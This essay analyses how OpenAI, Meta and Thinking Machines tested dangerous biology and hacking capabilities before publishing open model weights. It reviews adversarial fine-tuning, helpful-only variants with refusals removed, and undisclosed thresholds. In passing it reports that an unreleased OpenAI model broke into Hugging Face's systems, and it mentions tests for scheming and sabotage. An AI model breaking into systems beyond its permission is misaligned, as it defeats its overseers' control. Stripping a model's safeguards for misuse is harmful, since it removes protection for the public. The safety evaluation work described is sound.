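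By August 2025, OpenAI was placing the High threshold somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, which it had released three months after o3. A model slightly weaker than o3 would not be far below that threshold. If the fine-tuning study underestimated gpt-oss because of its small training sets or simple tools, the gap is even smaller. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether it held gpt-oss to the standard it had used for ChatGPT Agent. The model card states only that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying that High capability can be ruled out.

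The premise that lower scores mean less danger depends on proxy evaluations. In the tests OpenAI reports, no novice attempted laboratory work with gpt-oss. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for laboratory studies as further evidence, but the model card includes none. Comparing two models removes part of this problem, because a test that overstates one model's usefulness to a novice probably overstates the other's too. The models' order may then be right even if nobody knows what the scores mean in practice.

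Comparing gpt-oss with o3 doesn't account for the refusals and monitoring that OpenAI applies to people who use o3 but not to people who download gpt-oss. This shouldn't matter under OpenAI's framework, which judges a model's capability before considering safeguards. But OpenAI told METR that it classifies models through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". If o3's safeguards contributed to the judgment that it was below High, that part of the judgment does not apply to an open-weight model.

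OpenAI's finding on hacking depends little on the comparison with o3. A model that can't get through even the easier simulated networks on its own plainly can't automate whole attacks on defended targets. The evidence is weaker on whether gpt-oss could automate the search for flaws that matter in practice, because contest puzzles are only a rough substitute for real software. On that question the finding does rely on o3, whose results OpenAI calls comparable.

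### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had one hour to question the researchers. The draft contained results for o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried the method first. The reviewers therefore gave their advice in time for OpenAI to change its experiments on gpt-oss before running them.

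METR calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it improved elicitation or added tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be done within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. A study of novices in a laboratory would have been hard to complete in that time. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

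METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve its published account. METR states that this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material cut. In discussing how OpenAI responded to its request for clear criteria for High, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison concerned the subject of METR's main criticism, and without it readers can't tell what OpenAI changed between the two versions.

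METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. Its table of what OpenAI did with them looks like this, with the totals added:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | none made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

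According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as implemented. The difference from METR's count may come from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partially addressed. Such counts are a rough guide. For example, METR marked its request for graphs showing how biology and hacking scores rise with more computing at test time as implemented, although it found such graphs for only one test.

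Some of the advice improved the study. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added TroubleshootingBench as a second troubleshooting test.

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and reports that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it turned down was to measure what an attacker could do with a closed and an open model together, using the open one wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the exercise would reveal little. That is a fair answer about those tests, but it also means they can't measure one of the more obvious uses of an uncensored open model, which is to provide what closed models won't.

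### Why ProtocolQA mattered most

OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on three of the company's four earlier biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. Because OpenAI considered o3 below High, those three tests were now of little use for distinguishing models below High from models above it. If fine-tuning had also lifted gpt-oss past the experts on ProtocolQA, none of the four tests would have supported a finding below High.

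Giving one test so much weight is sensible because laboratory work often fails, and a novice who can't find out why will probably never finish. A model that is poor at troubleshooting may therefore fall short of High even if it can supply many facts. OpenAI says more generally in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has.

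One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. The TroubleshootingBench results added some support for the finding, since both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below that test's expert baseline. But the two tests measure much the same skill, so a flaw in the reasoning about troubleshooting would affect both.

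A possible flaw is that OpenAI defines High by how much a novice gains but compares the model with scientists who have PhDs. The fine-tuned gpt-oss solved 28% of the ProtocolQA problems, against 42% for the median expert. A model with that score could help novices considerably if they solve only 5% on their own, but it might not help them at all if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. OpenAI reports no novice scores on either test, so a model could score well below the experts and still provide the uplift that the definition describes.

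### The criteria that OpenAI did not publish

METR's main objection is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, or its reasons for choosing them.

A test can have more than one baseline. On Tacit Knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 76%, above the 63% of a strong individual expert but below the 80% of the experts' combined answers. Whether it passed depends on which baseline counts. METR appears to have used the lower one when it stated that o3 beat the experts on three tests, because o3 did not reach 80% either. OpenAI states in the model card that the expert baseline for TroubleshootingBench is also the indicative threshold, but it names no threshold for the other biology tests.

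OpenAI first answered that it decides through the holistic process quoted above. This has an advantage over a fixed rule, which would have treated the inflated scores from the early version of ProtocolQA as accurate. But the group making the decision could also discount a high score because it is inconvenient, and outsiders can't tell whether that or a fault in the test was the reason.

After the paper appeared, METR raised the matter again, and OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Preregistration means fixing the standard before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to get the answer they want. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. The reply makes it less likely that the group improvised its standard, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's claim.

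METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepts that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing, as TroubleshootingBench did during this study. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. This would have let METR see whether OpenAI's holistic judgment departed from the numbers, and in which direction, without requiring OpenAI to publish dangerous questions or give up that judgment.

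*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the framework, which predates gpt-oss, gives no details of the capability tests. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, with redactions where safety or intellectual property requires them. For gpt-oss, it published many scores but not the rule that connects them to the finding.

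### Later releases and changes to the rules

OpenAI released its next open-weight language models in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as versions of the two gpt-oss models fine-tuned to sort content according to a policy that the user writes. OpenAI did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* explains that OpenAI had trained the new models without additional biology or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case estimate still applied.

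This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, under which a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no new safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. It is also reasonable because an attacker could already download the original gpt-oss and would gain little from a version specialised in sorting content. However, the argument covers only what OpenAI had changed, not improvements in attackers' tools and training methods.

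OpenAI does not appear to have repeated the gpt-oss study on a newer model. LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists one further open-weight release, a model for removing personal data from text. In April 2026, OpenAI still called gpt-oss-120b its most advanced open model on its Hugging Face page. OpenAI's list of releases from late September to early November 2026 describes none as open-weight.

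OpenAI's rules for open weights also seem to be the same as before gpt-oss. Apart from its instruction to fine-tune open-weight models in testing, the April 2025 framework mentions open weights only when it lists releasing an existing model's weights among the changes that can trigger a new assessment. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, repeats the High definition for biology under the name "Tier 2". It doesn't mention open weights, only a model's "release and distribution strategy". In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

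OpenAI is now rewriting the framework it used for this decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August 2026 that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to two events that summer. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Neither event involved a release of open weights. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to designate Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026.

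## Meta's frameworks: thresholds defined by catastrophic outcomes

Meta starts from particular catastrophes and works backwards to the abilities that could help cause them, whereas OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model lets people do. Meta (2025) set out this approach in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published that February, two months before it released its open-weight Llama 4 models. A second version, from April 2026, commits Meta to capability training before it publishes a model's weights. Meta gave no results from such training when it announced its most capable open-weight model that October.

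### From catastrophe to capability

The first framework covers six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons ("CB").

| Outcome | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | AI breaks into a well-protected, company-sized network from start to finish without human help |
| Cyber 2 | AI finds and reliably exploits serious unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
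| Cyber 3 | Long-running scams, carried out at scale, cause widespread economic damage |
| CB 1 | People with low or moderate skill obtain known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact |
| CB 2 | Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones |
| CB 3 | Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities |

Meta includes an outcome only if it meets four conditions. There must be a plausible path to it that testers can simulate, and the harm must be devastating and large-scale. The harm must be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it has begun. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning existing tools don't already allow the same people to cause it at the same scale or cost.

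For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways attackers might bring it about. In one scenario under CB 1, small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex biology laboratory procedures. Meta then lists abilities a model would need to make this possible, such as reproducing complete laboratory protocols and interpreting images or data. It doesn't publish the detailed steps of its scenarios.

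Testers first check whether a model has the abilities on the list. If it doesn't, Meta continues training and keeps monitoring it. If it does, Meta tests further, sometimes with uplift studies, to find out whether the model would enable the scenario.

Meta reasons that each scenario is an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so if a model can't enable the scenario, nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. This holds only if attackers can't get around the scenario. A group that can't do the laboratory work even with a model's help might hire a trained technician and use the model for another part of the plan.

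### One scenario at three levels

The framework sorts models into three levels:

| Level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Releases it |
| High | Gives significant uplift, but doesn't enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario | Doesn't release it, and tries to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | Stops development |

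In the laboratory scenario, suppose three people who have taken a few biology courses want to grow a known pathogen, but their procedures keep failing. A moderate-risk model explains the textbook biology clearly, but the procedures fail about as often as before, so Meta could publish the model's weights.

A model rated high risk finds many of the group's mistakes. The group can now complete several steps it used to fail, but it still can't reliably complete the whole procedure. Meta would restrict the model to a core research team and look for ways to reduce the risk. If Meta succeeded, it could release the model. For an open-weight release, the risk would have to stay low even after other people retrained the model, and a model's refusals generally don't survive retraining.

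With a critical model, the group completes the procedure consistently, and could not have done so without it. Meta would pause development, limit access to a small number of experts and investigate whether any other obstacle would still prevent the group from causing a catastrophe, such as having no means of spreading the pathogen. If so, it would add that obstacle to its framework as a new scenario and reassess the model. Meta might then lower the model's rating to high, but would still keep the weights private.

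The decision to publish therefore depends mostly on the boundary between moderate and high risk, which Meta doesn't define numerically. In a footnote, Meta explains that evaluation science can't yet measure uplift definitively, so experts deliberate and senior managers approve the final assessment.

### What "uniquely enable" leaves out

Meta defines a model as uniquely enabling a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A dangerous model can fail to meet this definition just because another model is equally dangerous.

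Suppose 5% of novices complete the laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, 60% with a rival company's downloadable model, and 62% with Meta's new model. The new model is clearly dangerous, but it isn't "critical", because the scenario could occur without it. It doesn't quite fit the definition of "high" either, because a "high" model does not enable any scenario.

Meta would presumably rate the new model high risk if it gave significant uplift. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. The measured uplift is 2 percentage points if the comparison group can use the rival model and 57 points if it can't. With a 2-point uplift, Meta could rate the new model moderate risk and publish it.

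This is a literal reading, and Meta might not apply its rules that way. The Center for AI Policy's critique, *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, objects that "uniquely" is unclear and that Meta uses it to narrow the thresholds. The word does narrow the critical level, but the choice of comparison group matters more for a decision about publishing weights, because it can move a model from high to moderate.

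If the rival model is also downloadable, Meta could defend the comparison by arguing that its own release adds little risk. However, the definition doesn't distinguish downloadable models from hosted ones. A hosted rival might score just as well on laboratory questions while its developer still limits misuse. Publishing the weights of an equally able model would then add considerable danger that comparing the models' abilities wouldn't reveal.

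### Vague mitigations and demanding cyber scenarios

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Meta's commitments very general and its mitigations, where Meta describes them at all, "not promising". Meta's examples of mitigations are fine-tuning, misuse filters and response procedures, location checks, sanctions screening, and staged release.

Safety fine-tuning and filters offer little protection once the weights are public. Location and sanctions checks can control who downloads the model from Meta, but not who gets a copy from someone else. A staged release can help by giving software makers or health authorities time to prepare before the weights come out, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous afterward.

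The same commentary describes the cyber thresholds as very high. Under Cyber 1, a model would have to automate a complete attack on a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection, either quickly or for far less than criminals charge for such work. Under Cyber 2, it would have to find flaws that take teams of human experts a month or more on average. Many hospitals and small firms have much weaker defences than the network in Cyber 1, so a model could help attackers do serious damage without coming near that standard. Meta could reply that a model would reach the high risk level, and stay unreleased, before it could carry out a whole scenario. But Meta doesn't state how it measures significant uplift, so outsiders can't tell how far short of the full attack the high level begins.

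Meta says it does not fix the tests or the passing scores in advance because evaluation science is immature. This is a real difficulty, and an early version of OpenAI's ProtocolQA test did turn out to be faulty. But uncertain tests are also a reason to leave a margin for error before releasing model weights that nobody can withdraw, and Meta's first framework specifies no margin.

Meta also argues that benefits belong in the decision. It expects open models to help scientific research, among other things, and notes that such benefits are as hard to quantify as the risks. It promises to consider both for models below the critical threshold. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued more broadly in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that a balance of power is "the foundation of safety", and warned against concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions. His argument supports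 wide access in general, but doesn't help determine whether a particular set of weights would let a novice make a weapon.

The third reason is outside scrutiny. When Meta publishes weights, independent researchers can test the model and correct Meta's assessment. They can also fine-tune it, which outsiders usually can't do as freely with a hosted model. This work improves understanding of open models and helps developers make better decisions about the next one, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model being tested.

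### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated April 7, 2026. The company announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on its new Muse Spark model. The main question is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it.

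| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Uniquely enables a scenario | Substantially contributes to a scenario |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Dangers covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control over AI |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

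A model can be a material factor in an attack even if another model would have worked equally well. In the hypothetical example, the model that 62% of novices succeed with would substantially contribute to the scenario, regardless of the other model's score. Meta also changed its "net new" condition so that an outcome now qualifies if nobody could cause it with existing tools *without general-purpose AI*. The spread of capable models therefore no longer removes an outcome from the list.

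Meta kept part of the comparison with other models. Its definition of an uplift study still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models, which is hard to reconcile with the new baseline. Testers also still compare each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, and Meta promises to publish those results for context. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two criteria for rating a model critical. The other is that continued development alone, even before release, could substantially contribute to a scenario.

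The conditions for high-risk and critical-risk models changed less than their labels, which now look more permissive. The first framework also allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. For a critical-risk model, Meta used to promise to stop development until it had identified adequate mitigations. It now promises to continue only once it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

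Meta made the cyber scenarios easier to meet. Cyber 1 now concerns networks with typical security for their kind, whereas the earlier version required state-of-the-art protection. This addresses much of the complaint about high thresholds, although Meta doesn't list it among the key changes in its change log. Meta also added loss of control, which addresses another objection from the Center for AI Policy, that the first version covered only deliberate misuse.

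Meta also widened the range of models it assesses. It had defined frontier AI as models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models, so an open-weight model that trailed the leaders could fall outside the framework no matter how dangerous it was. The new definition includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already found capable of substantially contributing to a catastrophe. It also includes models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

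### Capability training before an open release

In the first framework, Meta promised to take account of tools and software that attackers could use to improve a model, but discussed fine-tuning mainly as something it does itself. The second framework is more explicit. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights or offering a fine-tuning service to customers, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most the model could do. Meta says only that it "may" build a helpful-only variant.

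This is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and as written it commits Meta more firmly to capability training than to removing refusals. Meta doesn't specify the attacker's budget, data or skill, beyond calling the adversaries it models competent and motivated. A few hours of training on public data and a long programme with specialist material might both satisfy the wording but produce quite different estimates.

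The new framework does set numerical thresholds for hacking. Testers begin with simple challenges, each involving one target and few defences, and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and won't release the model in that form until it has undergone harder tests.

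This first test is deliberately sensitive. If all the challenges were equally difficult and each attempt were independent, a model with about a 13% chance of success per attempt would reach 75% over ten attempts, because 1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75. To be rated high after the harder tests, a model might have to break through a realistic corporate network without setting off any alerts, or produce a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

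Meta applies the test separately to each planned form of release. Suppose a model scores 70% on website challenges when Meta tests it as a hosted service, and 80% after capability training. Meta could offer the hosted version immediately, while the open-weight version would be provisionally rated high. The same weights can therefore have two ratings, which makes sense because outsiders can do more to the open-weight version.

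The biological rules are harder to apply to open weights. To count as mitigated, a model rated above moderate risk must refuse dangerous requests or respond to them safely often enough. Meta's example is a refusal test called BioTIER, on which the model must respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a typical set. If those attacks include the kind of fine-tuning OpenAI used to remove gpt-oss's refusals, hardly any high-risk model could pass and have its weights published.

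If the set contains only clever prompts, a high-risk model could pass even though anyone who downloaded it could remove its refusals. The example doesn't show which reading is correct, but the first fits the rest of the framework better, since Meta states elsewhere that for open-weight releases it will consider attackers who continue a model's training.

### What Meta has released since 2025

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models as open weights, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. It only previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). A year later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, mainly for use in its own products. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Meta's earlier practice of letting anyone download and modify its models.

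Meta resumed open releases in August 2026 with Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Meta executive Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta's practice is thus more cautious than its framework, which doesn't prevent it from openly releasing its best model if that model is rated moderate risk.

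No adversarial fine-tuning estimate for Llama 4 appears to be public. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' finding that only OpenAI had reported one before a frontier open-weight release. Meta's second framework, which promises capability training, did not yet exist when Meta released Llama 4.

Muse Spark Open should be the first substantial test of that promise. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model met the thresholds for release under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The name is new, so Meta may have renamed or replaced the April document, whose wording may no longer apply exactly. The announcement includes no scores from a fine-tuned copy and doesn't mention capability training. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

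Meta also doesn't say in the announcement whether the model's risk was moderate before safeguards were added, or high until the safeguards reduced it to moderate. A hosted model could be reasonably safe to release in either case, but an open-weight model that started at high risk needs safeguards that survive further training. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, but fine-tuning can undo that training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes ready-made support for ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model, so an attacker wouldn't need to build the training software.

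Meta had already assessed related hosted models in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* and, in July, its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Those assessments can't replace one of the open-weight version. Under the April framework, moving a model from closed deployment to open release is an example of a change that calls for an updated report. Meta published the weights on October 15 with the full evaluation report still to come, so outsiders could not examine it while the release could still be delayed.

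## Thinking Machines' Inkling: testing the model with its refusals removed

Three months before Meta released Muse Spark Open, Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling. The company had fine-tuned private copies to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks related to weapons and hacking. It concluded that the copies gave no uplift beyond what existing open-weight models offered. That is plausible, because stronger open models were already available. But the company published no scores, and it reports no attempt to make the copies better at dangerous tasks.

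### A question about added risk

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them at a time, and accepts text, images and audio. Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, followed on July 30. Customers could train Inkling from the first day on Tinker, the company's paid fine-tuning service. In its launch post, *Inkling*, Thinking Machines calls the model a good base for customisation and concedes that it isn't the strongest available, open or closed. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

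The fullest account of the release decision is Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay from July 31, when both sets of weights were already public. The company writes that it mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. OpenAI had judged gpt-oss against a fixed threshold as well as by its marginal risk. The essay sets no such threshold and doesn't define "material".

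### Internal tests, outside testers and altered copies

The company's own tests covered three areas. It tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It tested how they responded to a broad range of harmful requests, including some in which they could use tools. It also gave them harmful prompts paired with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. The company reports that the models' results in all three areas were in line with those of other open-weight models.

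Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

| Tester | Field |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | CBRN and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Of the four testers, only FAR.AI worked on the weapons and hacking dangers that most capability thresholds cover. Thinking Machines summarises all four testers' findings in one sentence. The testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. FAR.AI's job was to draw out dangerous capabilities, so its finding was probably about capabilities, but Thinking Machines doesn't say so. Whether the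 finding was about capabilities or safeguards matters because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

Thinking Machines made helpful-only variants of both models, with their refusals removed, and ran them on its own CBRN and hacking tests. The company reports that the variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Even this limited testing went beyond common practice at the time. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether FAR.AI also tested these variants.

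### The missing scores

The company gives no CBRN or hacking scores for the released models or for the helpful-only variants. It doesn't name the models it compared them with on those tests, or say how many tasks it used, how much it spent on the fine-tuning, how far refusals fell, or whether the variants could browse the web. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, said the day after the launch that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US AI labs.

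The company also doesn't say whether it removed the comparison models' refusals. If it didn't, those models may have scored too low on the more openly dangerous questions. That would have made Inkling look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so this omission doesn't undermine the finding that Inkling is comparable to them. The choice of comparison models matters more, because that finding means little if the other models were unusually dangerous or if testers got poor results from all of the models.

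The safety scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) measure refusals. On FORTRESS, which includes requests about weapons and violence, Inkling handled 78.0% of the harmful prompts safely, compared with 77.6% for Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores are useful to a business building a chatbot on Inkling, but they are of little use for judging the risk from someone who intends to retrain the model. The company itself writes that nobody can treat refusals as a "durable safeguard" in an open-weight release.

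The general ability scores in the same model card are better evidence for the company's conclusion. On each of the card's 15 text-only tests, at least one of the five other open-weight models scored higher than Inkling. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal, GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. A model that trails this consistently in reasoning, coding and factual knowledge is unlikely to lead in biology or hacking. It could still lead if its training data were strong in one of those fields, so developers test those fields separately.

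No independent test of Inkling's CBRN or hacking abilities appears to have come out since its release. Outsiders have published general benchmarks, but these can't substitute for such tests.

### What removing refusals can reveal

AI companies commonly use helpful-only models in safety testing. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) describes one use, in which testers compare a model's harmful answers with those of a version that never refuses. If the answers are similar, the safeguards have failed. Zhao and Dong made helpful-only variants of popular open-weight models so that researchers outside the large companies could do this too.

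Thinking Machines instead wanted to find out whether Inkling's refusals were hiding dangerous knowledge. It reported that removing them "did not reveal substantially greater capability". Inkling may have had little such knowledge, or the tests may have used harmless questions that the released model was already answering, as most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss did. The refusal rates on Thinking Machines' tests would show which explanation is right, but the company didn't publish them.

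On either reading, the variants show what an attacker would get by removing the refusals, but not the effect of further training in biology or hacking, or of restoring documents that the company left out of the training data. The company writes in the model card that it filtered this data partly for safety, but it doesn't say which subjects it removed.

### Was this the worst case?

The training that Thinking Machines reports was meant only to make the models comply. The company describes no specialist data, practice on hacking challenges or rewards for correct answers in dangerous fields, all of which OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The model card says the variants were meant to estimate "latent capability with safeguards removed", which is more accurate than the July essay's description of the exercise as a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities".

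Thinking Machines evidently knew of the more demanding method. It cites the gpt-oss study as an example of using fine-tuning to find a model's true limits in dangerous fields, and credits OpenAI with the framework. It also writes in the launch post that it is "continuing to study" capability uplift in customisable models, so that work was unfinished when the weights were released.

The company's own development of Inkling-Small shows how much additional training can improve a model. On July 15, a preview version scored 52.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the company then continued reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two weeks. The released version scored 64.7%, slightly ahead of the much larger Inkling, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). But the score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing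 faults in software, rose by less than three points.

A 12-point gain in terminal work doesn't mean an attacker could gain 12 points in hacking. The developer had its own training software and probably far more computing power than most attackers could afford. But the example shows that a model can have considerable room to improve at a skill useful for hacking, which a test that only removes refusals can't detect. The company doesn't say whether it made Inkling-Small's helpful-only variant before or after those two weeks.

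In the gpt-oss tests, by contrast, OpenAI's capability training added little once it had removed the refusals and provided a browser. The same might have been true of Inkling. However, OpenAI attributed the small hacking gain partly to how thoroughly it had already trained gpt-oss, whereas Inkling was Thinking Machines' first major training effort, and its reasoning scores kept rising throughout reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines also tells customers that Inkling seems able to learn rapidly from fine-tuning. If so, it may learn dangerous subjects rapidly too.

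### Why matching existing models isn't enough

In the essay, Thinking Machines says that finding a model no more capable than its rivals is "important but not sufficient" to consider its release safe. A model can still add danger by making an existing capability easier to use, so the company also considered how Inkling handled images and audio, how easily people could customise it, and how accessible it was.

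Inkling's image and audio abilities could each affect its risk. A novice might show the model a photograph of a failed experiment instead of trying to describe it, and OpenAI had given gpt-oss's inability to read images as a reason for placing it below its High threshold. But rival open models already did better than Inkling on image tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 79.0% on one, compared with Inkling's 73.5%. Inkling's clearest advantage was in audio. It scored 56.6% on one test of spoken conversation, while the two other open models in the company's comparison scored about 24%.

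Inkling is hard to run because even when compressed it needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory, or four of Nvidia's B300 chips. Inkling-Small performs about as well on many tests and fits on one B300 when compressed, which makes it more accessible. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is almost the same size as Inkling-Small and about as capable, was already available to download.

The company's published reasoning on these factors is brief. It writes that neither model meaningfully broadens access to dangerous capabilities, because people can already download models at least as strong in those fields, and that defenders already face models at this level. Both arguments rely on the comparison of capabilities that the company had called insufficient. The company gives no separate results on whether audio or easier customisation would help an attacker.

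### The case for staged release

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps. A developer would first let a limited group use the model over the internet, then open a monitored service to everyone, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence justified. A model might also stay closed until defences improve.

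The early stages are supposed to strengthen those defences. Anthropic, for example, gave a small group of organisations early access to its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview to let them prepare before the public could use it. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune a model to find software flaws or detect attacks, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings to learn how its safeguards fail. Monitored public use would show how people try to misuse the model, while the developer can still respond.

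Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control over a model than ordinary online access does, but less than open weights do. On a service like Tinker, customers train the model on their own data and define what the training rewards, but the provider keeps the weights and can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines argues that this keeps most of the benefits of openness with less risk, though it acknowledges more potential for misuse than when customers can only send the model questions. How much safer this is than publishing the weights depends on how well the provider can detect someone training away the model's refusals, and the essay gives no evidence on that.

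The company also profits from this stage because it sells hosted fine-tuning. That is a reason to ask for evidence that its monitoring works, although being able to revoke access is a real advantage no matter who runs the service.

The company says its proposal is not a complete standard for releasing models. It doesn't yet know what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes should halt the process, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It promised a more detailed framework with criteria for access and for stopping. Until it has one, a developer could follow the stages and still publish the weights on weak evidence.

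### The first staged release

Thinking Machines had not used these stages for its first two models. PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026) notes that both came with downloadable weights at their full launch. The company first used the stages for Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 5, 2026) announced that the model was available on Tinker with its weights closed. Customers could fine-tune it immediately but couldn't download the results until the company released the weights.

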